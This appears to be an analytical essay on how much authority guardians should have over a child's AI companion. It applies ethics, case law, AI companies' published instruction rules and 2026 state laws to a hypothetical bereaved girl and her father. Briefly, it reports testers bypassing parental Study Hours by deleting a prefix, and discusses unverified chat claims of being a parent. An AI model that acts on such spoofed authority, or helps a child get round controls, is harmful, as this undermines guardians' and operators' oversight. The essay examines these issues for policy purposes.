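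A third ground is that children need one continuing decision-maker, or at most a few. In *The Goods of Parenting*, Brighouse and Swift (2014) imagine a society in which experts on babies hand children over to experts on toddlers, and so on as the children grow. Each expert might be excellent, but no child would have a parent. Swift explains in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion* that such a child would lack an adult to identify with who both loves them and has authority over them. Children learn self-control and concern for others partly through that identification. The adult needs room to act on his own judgement. A father who chose every bedtime story from an official manual would be a poor parent even if the manual were good, and one who needed an app's approval for each decision would be in much the same position.

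Continuity is a reason to have few decision-makers, but it doesn't make their decisions right. Many children also do well with parents in two homes. How much continuity matters depends partly on age. A sixteen-year-old needs less direction than a toddler, which is the idea behind the principle of evolving capacities. In *Why the Family?*, Ferracioli (2015) objects that the interests Brighouse and Swift rely on don't account for the different stages and cultural settings of family life.

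The last basis for guardians' authority is the parent's own interest in the relationship. Brighouse and Swift argue that raising a child gives many adults something they can't get from a friend, lover or pet. The child depends on the parent, trusts him completely and shows him what she feels, while he has to act for her good and prepare her to manage without him. On this view, Nadia's father isn't being petty if he feels hurt that she now tells an AI companion about her day.

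Swift tests the idea by supposing that robots could raise children as well as parents do, or even slightly better. Many people would still want adults to keep the chance to be parents, and he thinks this preference could be reasonable even if children missed some benefits. So if a companion comforted Nadia better than her father does, that alone would not justify letting it replace him.

The objection is that this makes a child serve an adult's happiness. Swift answers that the valuable part of parenting is looking after the child's interests, so parents have only the rights that this kind of relationship requires. Brighouse and Swift also warn that loving parents are tempted to hold on to a child for their own sake. Her father's loneliness gives him good reason to try to win back their bedtime conversations, but it wouldn't justify keeping her away from her aunt.

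### Three standards for overriding a guardian

Doctors and judges have traditionally used the best interests standard. Taken literally, it requires a guardian to choose whatever would do the child the most good, and allows others to step in when the guardian doesn't. Diekema, an American paediatrician and ethicist, thinks this is the wrong test for intervention. People disagree about what is good for a child, and the standard doesn't determine whose values should prevail. It also requires more of parents than anyone expects. Parents may drive a child across town to buy themselves a coffee, even though the child would be safer at home.

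He would replace it with the harm principle, under which the state may override parents only if their decision puts the child at significant risk of serious harm compared with the other options. He also requires that the harm be imminent and that the treatment the parents have refused be necessary, proven to work and clearly better for the child than what they prefer. There must be no less intrusive option. The state would also have to intervene in all similar cases, and most parents would have to find the intervention reasonable.

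Diekema illustrates the limits with the case of Colin Newmark, a boy in Delaware whose parents refused chemotherapy for his cancer. Without treatment he would die, but treatment offered less than a 40% chance of survival and could itself kill him. Delaware's Supreme Court sided with the parents.

Lynn Gillam, an Australian clinical ethicist, developed the zone of parental discretion as a way of applying the harm principle. Inside the zone, parents may make choices that are good enough but not the best. *Navigating the Zone of Parental Discretion* (Stewart, 2018) sets out the method in two stages. The first is to establish what the parents want, how it would affect the child, and whether the effects would probably amount to significant harm. The second is to consider what overriding the parents would do to the child, and whether that would be worse. In *Decision-making at the borderline of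 viability* (Gillam, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2017), Gillam reduces this to whether we are "sure enough" that the parents' decision is "bad enough".

Saunders (2020) notes that harm-based tests have become so popular that some writers speak of a "harm consensus". *Harm is all you need?* (Birchley, 2015) argues that these tests are no clearer than the best interests test. English courts already apply a harm threshold before removing a child from her parents. Birchley describes four very similar cases in which a childless couple living in Britain sought fertility treatment in Africa and returned with a baby who was not genetically theirs, although the woman believed she had given birth. All the couples cared for the babies very well. One judge removed the child permanently, partly because he would grow up with false beliefs about his birth, but the press reported that in two other cases the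 couple kept the baby.

Birchley also notices that English judges avoid the word "harm" when they sympathise with the parents. His point about tone is a good one, because telling a grieving father that something else might help Nadia more would be kinder, and probably more effective, than telling him that he is harming her. His point about vagueness is less damaging, because even a vague harm threshold can leave most ordinary decisions with parents, whereas a vague duty to do what is best leaves every decision open to challenge.

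### The three standards applied to Nadia's father

The table shows how each standard would probably apply to the father's three instructions to the companion, assuming he is a loving parent and the companion has done nothing dangerous.

| Instruction | Best interests | Harm principle | Zone of parental discretion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop discussing her mother | Overruled if the stories help Nadia even slightly | Stands | Stands if she can talk about her mother elsewhere, doubtful if she can't |
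| Tell him what she says | Limited to whatever is best for her | Stands unless telling him would endanger her | Stands unless telling him would probably cause significant harm |
| Delete itself | Allowed if ending is best, but with notice and a copy of her stories | Stands | Stands for most children, though erasing the only copy of the stories is harder to defend |

The best interests standard interferes most with guardians' authority. If someone could show that twenty minutes of stories a night did Nadia a little good, her father would have to allow them, even if he had sensible reasons to refuse. Someone would also have to decide what was best, and the company running the companion would be a poor choice.

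Under Diekema's test, the companion could almost never justify staying against the father's wishes. The test requires proof that an intervention works, and no trial has shown that AI companions help bereaved children.

Diekema's harm principle and Gillam's zone of parental discretion differ most over slow harm. Suppose Nadia's father also forbids any mention of her mother at home. She faces no emergency, so Diekema would put off intervention and try to work with him. Gillam doesn't separately require harm to be imminent, so several years of silence could count as a significant setback if they were likely to leave Nadia unable to talk about her feelings.

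But Gillam's method also requires considering what overriding him would do. In the case of a very premature baby, Gillam and colleagues compare palliative care that the parents support with intensive care that they don't, because the parents' attitude will also affect the child's life. Similarly, Nadia could realistically either lose the companion and have a father who feels respected, or keep it and have a father who feels that a company has taken his place. Keeping it would be better for her only if losing the talks would harm her very seriously.

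The standards may disagree less than the table suggests. *Limits on Parental Discretion in Medical Decision-Making* (2024) argues that much of the conflict between them is superficial, because they often give the same guidance or address different problems. According to Salter (2026), parents should promote the child's interests while balancing them against other obligations, whereas a clinician's main responsibility is the child's health. Similarly, best interests could guide Nadia's father as he decides, and the harm principle or the zone could limit when anyone else may overrule him.

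A companion can also warn him what deletion would erase without overruling him. If he still wants to go ahead, the decision is his.

### Why bereavement strains a guardian's authority

A surviving parent is often grieving too. Nadia's father may forbid talk of her mother because he can't bear to hear about her, and tell himself that he is helping Nadia move on. Diekema and Gillam would both disregard his reasons and consider only the effect on the child. Bioethics Today's *Parental Reasons, Ethical Responses* describes a recent dispute over whether a parent's reasons should matter. Moore and Caruso Brown argue that they can make an otherwise unacceptable decision acceptable, or an otherwise acceptable one unacceptable, while several commentators criticize letting reasons settle what is permissible.

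Stewart's example of Holly shows why the question is difficult. Holly is eleven, has cerebral palsy and is severely undernourished. Her parents refuse a feeding tube because they want her to keep the pleasure of eating, and because they fear she will grow too heavy for them to lift. Their worry about lifting her is partly about themselves, but they will have to care for her for years, and she will suffer too if they hurt their backs.

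Diekema and Gillam seem right that a selfish reason doesn't turn a harmless decision into a harmful one. But reasons help predict what happens next. A father who removes the companion so that Nadia will talk to him will probably be there at nine o'clock. If he removes it to escape the subject, he may leave the room the next time she mentions her mother, and he needs help more than a ruling on whether he was entitled to delete it.

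*What's in It for the Kid?*, a paper on children with severe disabilities, points out that one less-than-ideal choice may make no measurable difference but several together may. Nadia's father might put away the photographs, cancel the counsellor, stop visiting her aunt and delete the companion. Each choice might fall within his discretion, but together they would create a house in which nobody speaks about her mother. Anyone who judged only the instruction to the companion would miss their combined effect.

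With only one parent left, Nadia has nobody else at home to notice if her father is making a mistake, so she needs a check on him more. But she also has more to lose from a fight with him, and continuity matters more to a child who has just lost a parent.

Her father has a great advantage over the companion because he sees whether she eats, sleeps and laughs with her friends. The companion has only what she types, mostly at the worst time of her day. If she writes that nobody cares about her, he may know that the two of them spent the afternoon baking together. He may still misunderstand her, but that is a reason for him to ask more questions, not for the companion to assume that its own view is more complete.

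### When several adults have a claim

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Troxel v. Granville* (2000) arose after Brad Troxel, the father of two girls, killed himself in 1993. He had regularly brought the girls to stay with his parents at weekends. Some months after his death, the girls' mother, Tommie Granville, limited the grandparents to one short visit a month. They went to court, and a Washington State judge ordered a weekend each month and a week every summer because he thought this was good for the girls.

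The Supreme Court sided with the mother, with six justices rejecting the order for different reasons. Justice O'Connor, writing for four of them, said that courts must presume that a fit parent acts in her child's best interests and must give her decision "special weight". A judge may not overrule her simply because he thinks another decision would be better. In dissent, Justice Stevens objected that the child has interests of her own in such cases and may need protection from arbitrary decisions, even by a fit parent.

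*Troxel* limits American courts, so it doesn't oblige a company to follow a father's instructions. Its reasoning still applies fairly well to Nadia's case. If a judge needs more than a difference of opinion to overrule a fit parent about a child's visits with loving grandparents, a company should need at least as much to overrule a parent about a child's use of its product. Stevens's objection is a good reason to make sure someone hears Nadia before her father decides.

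The presumption doesn't help when two guardians disagree, since both can claim it. Suppose a court had made Nadia's grandmother a second guardian, and she wanted the talks to continue. England's Children Act 1989 generally lets each person with parental responsibility act alone and leaves disputes they can't resolve to the courts. With software, that could let whoever reaches the settings first decide. Pausing the talks while the guardians argue would be fairer than deletion, because either of them could still get their way afterwards.

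A new step-parent may care for a child every day without any legal authority over her. Granville's new husband gained that authority when he adopted the girls. If Nadia's father remarries, he could let his wife decide when the tablet goes off, but marriage alone would not normally entitle her to erase the stories about Nadia's mother. She should be especially careful about that subject, because Nadia could easily take a ban on it as an attempt to replace her mother.

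A foster carer may see a child more than any other adult does but have the least legal power over her. That power may be split between a birth parent and a court or public agency. The Children Act lets someone without parental responsibility who is looking after a child do what is reasonable to protect her welfare. A foster carer could therefore switch off a companion that talked to a child sexually, but should ask before permanently deleting her record of a dead parent. If the child has moved three times in a year, her companion may be the only listener she has had in every home. That continuity is a reason for the adults to preserve her stories through the next move, and perhaps her talks with the companion as well.

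Kinship carers, such as grandparents and aunts, often have legal custody. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), Sarah Prince had custody of her nine-year-old niece, Betty Simmons. Both were Jehovah's Witnesses, and one evening Prince let Betty offer religious magazines to passers-by on a street corner. Massachusetts convicted Prince under its child labour law. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction and said that "neither rights of religion nor rights of parenthood are beyond limitation". Betty had begged to come and believed that preaching was her duty, so the state overruled both guardian and child. A rule that protects children from an AI companion could likewise apply even if Nadia and her father both wanted an exception.

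A dead parent may also have left wishes. Perhaps Nadia's mother set up the companion in her last weeks, told it the family stories herself and asked her husband never to delete it. He has good reasons to take her request seriously, because she knew Nadia well, he may have promised to honor it, and it will matter to Nadia that her mother wanted her to have the stories.

But Nadia's mother could not foresee how the talks would affect her, and if Swift is right that parents' authority depends on what the living relationship requires, he does not have to obey the mother's wish. Her relatives don't inherit her authority either. The trial judge in *Troxel*, who otherwise favoured the grandparents, told them they could not take their dead son's place. The fairest way to honour the mother's wish might be to keep the stories even if the companion is removed.

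### Abusive or neglectful guardians

All four grounds weaken when a guardian abuses or seriously neglects a child. He may know her very well and use what he knows to frighten her. Continuity with him may be what hurts her, and his interest in the relationship can't justify that harm, because that interest lies in caring for her. *Troxel* protects only fit parents, and *Prince* confirms the state's power to protect children when parents don't.

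In law, though, a guardian who does something terrible usually keeps his authority until a court limits or removes it. The court must first hear evidence and give him a chance to answer. Even then, judges with witnesses, medical records and DNA tests can reach opposite conclusions on similar facts, as Birchley's four cases show. A companion has only the child's account, which a ten-year-old may have typed while angry about something minor, such as her bedtime.

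Professionals who meet families in person can misread them too. In writing about medical neglect, the Canadian Paediatric Society describes situations in which the professional has overlooked other treatment options or doesn't understand what is influencing the family's choices. A companion might take "Dad didn't make dinner again" as neglect when Nadia's grandmother was cooking, and a false alarm would bring an investigation into a grieving home. A frightened child may also type nothing about real abuse, so the companion might miss it, which could leave her in danger.

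An AI system should never decide that a guardian's authority has lapsed. If a court has removed the authority of Nadia's father, the operator should follow the order and end his access to the account. If there is no order but the companion has grounds for serious concern, someone who can visit the home, speak to Nadia alone and hear her father's side should investigate. Until then, the operator may have to block an instruction that would endanger her, such as one to show her father her account of being hit. This protects her temporarily without giving the companion a guardian's authority.

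The companion can refuse most harmful instructions without judging the father. If he told it to say that Nadia's mother died because Nadia had been naughty, it should refuse, however good a father he had been.

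## Whose instructions AI companies tell their systems to follow

Rules that a company wrote in advance largely determine whether a companion would refuse to tell Nadia that her naughtiness killed her mother. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules, and both companies rank the people who may instruct their models without including guardians in the ranking.

### OpenAI's chain of command

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, assigns every instruction one of five levels of authority and tells the model to follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict (OpenAI, 2025). The Model Spec calls the operator the "developer".

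| Level | Who sets it | Example for Nadia's companion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | OpenAI, and nobody can override it | Don't encourage her to cut herself off from people |
| System | OpenAI, which can vary it by product or by the user's age | Take extra care because she is a minor |
| Developer | The company or school that builds on the model | Use this name and this cheerful manner |
| User | Whoever is typing | "Tell me about the day we looked for the sea" |
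| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context alone can override | Keep replies fairly short |

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company prefers a ranking to a model that obeys whichever instructions seem good for society. With such a model, OpenAI would in effect be settling moral questions for everyone who uses it. That is a fair reason not to let a companion decide for itself whether Nadia or her father is right, but someone still has to decide where each of them ranks.

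OpenAI revised its rulebook, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and concluded that the chain of command is fundamentally the same.

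Some of the new guidance does apply to Nadia. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might feel after learning more or thinking longer, but not to treat its guess as the user's decision. Its example is someone who might regret sending an angry email. If Nadia asked for something drastic at midnight, the companion could suggest that she think about it until Saturday, but it shouldn't tell her what she really wants. "Care" includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, and her father is affected even if he never messages the companion. His grief is therefore a reason for the companion to be tactful, but it doesn't give him authority to instruct the model.

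OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow its new rulebook (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### What a guardian can do under these rules

The software around the model labels each message with its source. OpenAI has labels for the company, the developer, the user, the model and tools such as web search, but none for guardians. If Nadia's father picks up her tablet and types "Stop discussing her mother", the model receives this as a user message, with the same rank as hers.

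Under OpenAI's rules, when two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one replaces the earlier. If a model applied this literally, Nadia's father could impose his ban at half past eight and Nadia could lift it at nine. A capable model might notice the change of voice and hesitate, but it couldn't use the ranking to decide whom to obey. If Nadia instead pasted in a text message from her father, his words would have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gave them some, because OpenAI tells the model to treat quoted text as information.

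OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the parental controls available once a parent links an account to a teenager's. The parent can set Quiet Hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode. The parent can also adjust settings for sensitive content and data, and OpenAI alerts parents in a few high-risk situations. The first version, in September 2025, already let parents switch off memory and voice conversations.

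None of this fits the father's instructions well. He could block the nine o'clock talks with Quiet Hours, or turn off memory so that ChatGPT stopped bringing up the stories. But OpenAI lists no setting for blocking a single subject, such as her mother. He also couldn't have the conversations reported to him, since parents cannot read them, according to Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026). A guardian's authority over the product is limited to the settings the company chooses to offer.

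### The Under-18 Principles and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI added a section on teenagers to the Model Spec in December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) summarises these Under-18 Principles, which cover ages 13 to 17, as four commitments:

- put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals
- promote real-world support, including offline relationships
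- treat teenagers like teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults
- be transparent by setting clear expectations

The model should also take extra care in higher-risk areas, including self-harm, disordered eating and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. OpenAI counts the principles among its hard rules, so operators and users cannot switch them off.

In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI says that the model should encourage teenagers to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. This guidance treats guardians as a source of help, but it doesn't cover disagreements between a guardian and a child about something that isn't dangerous, which make up most of Nadia's conflict with her father. The commitment to real-world support would favour nudging her towards him, while the commitment to treating teenagers like teenagers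 would favour listening to her, so following both might not settle how the model should respond.

OpenAI updated the principles on 18 August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. ChatGPT should now avoid using romantic language with users under 18, encouraging emotional dependence, or implying that it has feelings or consciousness. These restrictions push ChatGPT towards the plain style that most adolescents in Kim, Xie and Yang's experiment liked less. It could still be kind about Nadia's stories, but saying "I missed you today" would break the rules.

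Adults get some protection too. Since October 2025, a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties" has discouraged language that could add to a user's isolation or emotional reliance, even if the user sees the model as a companion. Because the section is at root level, a company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's model isn't allowed to override it by writing a needier persona. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the app that does the user no good. A father who suspects that the company manufactured his daughter's wish would want to know that, although a stated intention is weaker evidence than a published measurement.

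All this guidance is for teenagers, and Nadia is ten. If she used ChatGPT anyway and it estimated that she was under 18, she would get the version for 13- to 17-year-olds.

### What the tests cover

OpenAI has begun publishing under-18 evaluations in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. By OpenAI's account, they test how a model handles topics including sexual content, violence, eating disorders, self-harm and age-restricted goods. The list does not include grief, emotional dependence or disputes between a child and a guardian. A model could score perfectly in every listed area and still tell a bereaved child each night that nobody else understands her. In March 2026, OpenAI also released a wider set of tests, designed to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples. A few short examples are poor evidence of how a model will behave over months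 of nightly conversations.

Outside testers have been much harsher. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026 by Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, using the same ones on the same kinds of accounts before and after the August launch.

ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play. But after the launch it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought were warranted, and it fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five harms the institute considers most severe. It also still talked like a friend when a supposed teenager treated it like a person. That last failure matters most for Nadia, because she treats her companion as a person every night and the August update was meant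 to prevent such responses.

The institute also found weaknesses in the guardian's controls. A teenager could leave Study Hours by deleting the prefix "@study" from the message box, and a "Show me the answer" option let students skip the tutoring. The alerts to parents were unreliable.

The testers were posing as teenagers, so the results don't show how often real teenagers come to harm. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the teen mode from anything else OpenAI changed during those weeks. The institute takes some of its funding from companies whose products it assesses, though it says it has full editorial independence. These limitations do little to weaken the simpler findings, such as that deleting one word could get around Study Hours, which parents who set them expect to stay in force.

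### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It ranks Anthropic first, then operators, then users, and calls all three principals. This ranking is looser than OpenAI's. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Claude should treat an operator roughly like a fairly trusted employer, following an instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. Operators can't remove certain protections for users. Claude must tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and must give basic safety information when a life is at risk.

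A person's rank depends on their role in the conversation. Nadia's father would be a user if he typed into her chat. Otherwise he would be an outsider, though Claude should still consider his interests. But Anthropic lets an operator specify how users rank and give one of them authority over only some matters. A companion company could therefore instruct Claude to let a guardian's account set the hours and subjects of conversation but not obtain transcripts. A company building on OpenAI's model could put a similar rule in a developer instruction.

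Anthropic also tells Claude to be warier of instructions that loosen its behaviour than of those that make it more careful. If an unverified message claiming to be from Nadia's father asked Claude to avoid a violent topic, Claude could comply, since doing so would do little harm if the claim were false. "Tell me everything she said" deserves much more suspicion. "Stop discussing her mother" is harder to classify, because it asks Claude to hold back, but silence may not be the careful option for a child four months after her mother's death.

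Anthropic lets Claude support users who rely on it emotionally while helping them find other sources of support. It wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted person who cares about them, because the contact does them good and not out of compulsion. This is close to the approach that seemed best for a bereaved child, who should find other people to support her before she loses the companion.

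The Mainstream's *OpenAI updates Model Spec to prioritise teenager safety on ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s to use its own Claude app and was working on a way to detect them. Other organisations may build products for minors on Anthropic's models if they add safeguards such as age checks, content filters and monitoring, obey children's privacy law, and tell users that they are talking to an AI. Because some children will use Claude anyway, the constitution asks it to respond in an age-appropriate way when there are signs that a user is a minor, without jumping to conclusions from weak evidence. A message such as "I miss my mum" is weak evidence because adults write it too.

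Anthropic closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors. A strict age limit keeps many children from forming a bond with the product. For a child who has already formed one, enforcing the limit ends contact suddenly, much as Character.AI did when it withdrew open-ended chat, but possibly without the four weeks' notice that Character.AI gave.

### Google's family accounts

Google gives guardians a more formal role. In May 2025 it began opening its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link, Google's parental control service. Google notifies parents when their child first uses Gemini, and they can switch it off. For a ten-year-old, this is better than a rule against her using the chatbot, because the company knows that she is a child and which adult is responsible for her.

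But it mostly just lets that adult turn access on or off. Nadia's father could end her access to Gemini in a minute, but he would have no obvious way to ask for shorter talks about her mother or a copy of the stories. A guardian account also doesn't make the model suitable for children. Common Sense Media rated both the under-13 and teenage versions of Gemini "High Risk" in September 2025, partly because they seemed to be the adult product with extra safety features.

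### Proving who is who

A parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts when one sends an invitation and the other accepts. This doesn't show that one is the other's guardian, and OpenAI describes no check of guardianship in its announcement of ChatGPT for Teens. A fifteen-year-old could link to an older cousin. Google's checks of parental consent have included a payment card, which is decent evidence that someone is an adult but not much evidence of whose parent they are.

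Stronger proof has drawbacks. A birth certificate names a parent but doesn't show whether a court has since removed that parent's authority, and every family would have to give a chatbot company more documents. It makes sense to ask for more proof when a mistake would do more damage. A linked account might be enough to pause the conversations, but the company should ask for better evidence before it releases or erases a child's records.

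If Nadia's mother set up the family's accounts, the only guardian the company recognises may be dead. Unless Nadia's father knew his wife's password, he would have to prove her death and that he is Nadia's guardian before he could change a bedtime setting. Operators should have a simple procedure for transferring control to the surviving parent and keep the child's account running during the transfer.

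Many children of Nadia's age use AI on a shared family device, where their protections and privacy may depend entirely on whose account they use. If Nadia talks to the companion through her father's adult account, nothing prompts the software to apply a child's protections. Her father can scroll up and read every conversation, whatever the company's policy on teenagers' privacy, and the companion might mention the drive to the sea when he opens it to ask for a recipe.

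Age estimates also fail. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, OpenAI's model estimates age from the account's age, the user's active hours, usage patterns, topics of conversation and stated age. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would default to the under-18 version when it wasn't confident. In the institute's tests, however, accounts registered to adults never switched to that version during many days of use, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A grieving child might be especially easy to mistake for an adult, since she may be awake at midnight discussing a funeral and how to cook for two. Mistaking an adult for a child matters less, but it still burdens a bereaved man who has to prove his age before he can talk freely about his wife.

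None of these checks helps when someone types "This is her dad" into the chat. The companion shouldn't obey as if it had verified the claim, or accuse Nadia of making it up. It could say that it can't tell who is typing, explain where the guardian settings are, and avoid the disputed subject for the evening if she doesn't seem to need to talk about it. It shouldn't summarise earlier conversations or erase anything because of that message, since it couldn't undo either if the writer turned out to be someone else, such as a cousin.

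### A maths tutor told to stay on the subject

Suppose Nadia's school gives her a tutoring AI instructed to discuss only mathematics. Halfway through a fractions exercise, she types, "My mum used to help me with these and she died."

The school is the operator here, so it outranks both Nadia and her father. Its instruction is also reasonable. Teachers don't want thirty children chatting about football, and a tutor that became every lonely pupil's confidant would create the same problems as a companion, though nobody had chosen to take them on. OpenAI says that educators should stay in control of AI in classrooms. The Quiet Hours that a father sets on his daughter's own account would not apply to the school's tutor, so he would have to take any request to the school.

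The table sets a literal reading of the school's instruction beside what the two companies' rules appear to imply.

| What Nadia types | Literal reading | OpenAI's rules | Anthropic's rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her mother has died | Next fraction | Say something kind, suggest a trusted adult, return to maths when she is ready | The same, and say that it can only help with maths here |
| She wants to talk about her mother every lesson | Next fraction | Keep mainly to maths and encourage her to talk to people | Say openly that it can't do this and suggest who can |
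| She wants to die so she can be with her mother | Next fraction | Stop the lesson, urge her to get an adult now, give crisis help | The same, whatever the school wrote |

OpenAI's rules weigh against a literal reading of the school's instruction because the model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. The school presumably wanted to prevent distraction, and no head teacher would want the tutor to ignore a child's bereavement and carry on with fractions. The decision would be harder if the school had explicitly forbidden any reply to personal remarks. Even then, the tutor should still be able to briefly suggest speaking to a teacher, because the commitment to real-world support is part of the Under-18 Principles, which take precedence over a school's instructions. But those principles are written for ages 13 to 17, and the model can apply them only if it knows or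 suspects that the pupil is a minor, so a school with ten-year-olds should state their age in its instructions.

Anthropic's rules are clearer about the ordinary case, because Claude must always tell users what it can't help with. Claude would satisfy both the school and the constitution by saying, "I'm so sorry about your mum. I'm only set up for maths here, but Mrs Patel would want to know, and we can stop for today if you like."

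The school could remove this guesswork by adding two lines to the model's instructions that tell the tutor to respond briefly and kindly if a pupil mentions a death, and name the member of staff to suggest. The school should also decide what the tutor remembers. The tutor doesn't need to remember the story of the drive to the sea, but if it keeps no note at all, the next day's exercise might be about a girl who bakes a cake with her mother and cuts it into eight slices. In the October 2026 Model Spec, as Mowshowitz describes it, OpenAI asks the model to use what it knows about a user quietly where it can, without giving away private information, so the tutor could make the problem about pizza instead.

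## What the laws of 2026 let guardians and children decide

From 1 January 2027, a tutoring AI in New York could break the law by remembering from an earlier lesson that Nadia's mother is dead, even if it used this only to avoid mentioning mothers in fractions problems. In California, her father will be able to let an AI companion remember it. The two governors signed these laws less than seven weeks apart.

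California's law and China's measures mostly give powers to guardians, though both set some fixed limits. New York's law binds guardians along with everyone else, and a bill in the US Congress would go further.

| Law | In force | What a guardian can decide | What a guardian can't change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | 1 January 2027, most duties from 1 July 2027 | Memory, notifications, time limits, and access for under-16s | No encouraging emotional reliance or evasion of parental controls |
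| New York, S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Nothing on the barred features | Twelve barred features, including memory of personal matters |
| China, interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Consent for under-14s, parental controls | Minor mode, no virtual relatives |
| US Congress, GUARD Act | Not passed | Nothing on access | No AI companions for under-18s |

### California's parent-only settings

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the final text of Adam's Law, lists the settings that a companion must start with for anyone under 18:

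- persistent memory off
- push notifications off
- no more than one hour in a single session
- no more than two hours a day across all of the operator's companions

Only a parent or legal guardian can change these settings. The operator must also let that adult disable access completely for a child under 16.

This would reverse the default in Nadia's dispute with her father. At present, her companion remembers the stories until he objects. Under Adam's Law, it would forget them each night unless he turned memory on, so if he never opened the settings, he would in effect have decided against it. Nadia couldn't turn memory on herself and would have to ask him, which might start the conversation she has been avoiding.

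The law doesn't require operators to let a guardian ban a single subject, such as the child's mother. A guardian's order to delete everything could also fail. If a conversation indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, the operator may have to keep the record for at least three years, and it can't delete the child's account during that time.

Turning memory off doesn't erase anything either. The law defines memory as the use of earlier conversations in later ones, so the company might still hold the transcripts. A separate rule bars the company from selling a child's personal information and limits what else it can do with that information. This gives Nadia some protection, as an adult, against the use of what she confided at ten.

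Some limits apply whatever her father wants. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming to have emotions, or claiming to understand her because of a special relationship. They must also stop it from encouraging her to get around parental controls or hide her use. A promise to always be there would probably count as encouraging reliance. Listening to the story about the sea probably wouldn't, although a child may come to rely on a companion that comforts her well every night even if it never encourages her to.

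Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the new law replaces the protections for minors in California's first companion law, SB 243. Those protections included a reminder every three hours to take a break. On a plain reading, the old protections end in January and most of the new ones begin in July, which leaves a six-month gap. The general duties to disclose that a chatbot is artificial and to have a suicide protocol continue throughout.

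An operator can avoid most of the new duties by excluding children, but it must then check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Parents therefore have something to control only if the operator decides to admit children.

### A child with no linked parent

If no parent's account is linked to the child's, nobody can change the defaults. The child can use the companion for up to two hours a day, and that limit stays in place even at 17. The companion also won't remember her from one evening to the next.

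These are sensible limits for a child whose father ignores every invitation to link an account. He wouldn't use the control that disables access either, so a child who gets little adult attention would keep her companion, though it would be forgetful. If her father were attentive, she might lose the companion or have one that remembers everything.

The lock makes less sense when a child has a caring adult who isn't her legal guardian. A foster carer or step-parent without legal authority can't change the settings. If the only linked account belonged to Nadia's mother, the mother's choices would stay in place until the company transferred control. The oddest case is an emancipated 17-year-old, whom the law has freed from her parents' control. She is still a child under Adam's Law, but her parents don't qualify as parents under it, so apparently nobody could change her defaults.

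All this depends on the company knowing that the user is a child. Eichen and Leong write that California will require operating systems to collect a user's age when someone sets up an account, then pass an age bracket to each app that requests it. If Nadia uses a tablet that her father set up for himself, the app will receive a signal that she is an adult.

### New York's barred features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features". When the user is under 18, a companion may not:

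- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, or deceive the child about being a machine
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with her or is an authority figure
- offer personal opinions, emotional appeals or flattery
- raise her feelings beyond a direct response to what she typed
- use personal matters, or information about her health or well-being, that it learned from her more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
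- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help
- promote or facilitate self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, or produce sexual material
- put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails

The state attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship or deceive children. The law covers almost any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language, so it applies to general chatbots and probably most AI tutors, as well as products sold as companions.

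The law has no exception for parental consent. An operator may offer these features only to users it has determined to be adults. Nadia's father couldn't restore the companion's memory even if he listened to her, thought about it for a month and got a counsellor's support. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, calling it the country's strongest law on children's AI safety.

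### What New York's rules would mean for Nadia

Suppose that at nine on Monday evening, Nadia tells the companion about the drive to the sea. By nine on Tuesday evening, more than twelve hours have passed and she has started a new session, so the companion can't bring the story up. If she asks whether it remembers the sea, it would have to explain that it can't use what she told it before. If she told the story again, the companion could discuss it for the rest of that session.

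This limit would help some children, because a companion that forgets is less likely to feel like an irreplaceable friend. Nadia might start to prefer talking to her father, who may have been in the car. But she may also feel hurt when a companion she has talked to for months no longer has any record of who her mother was.

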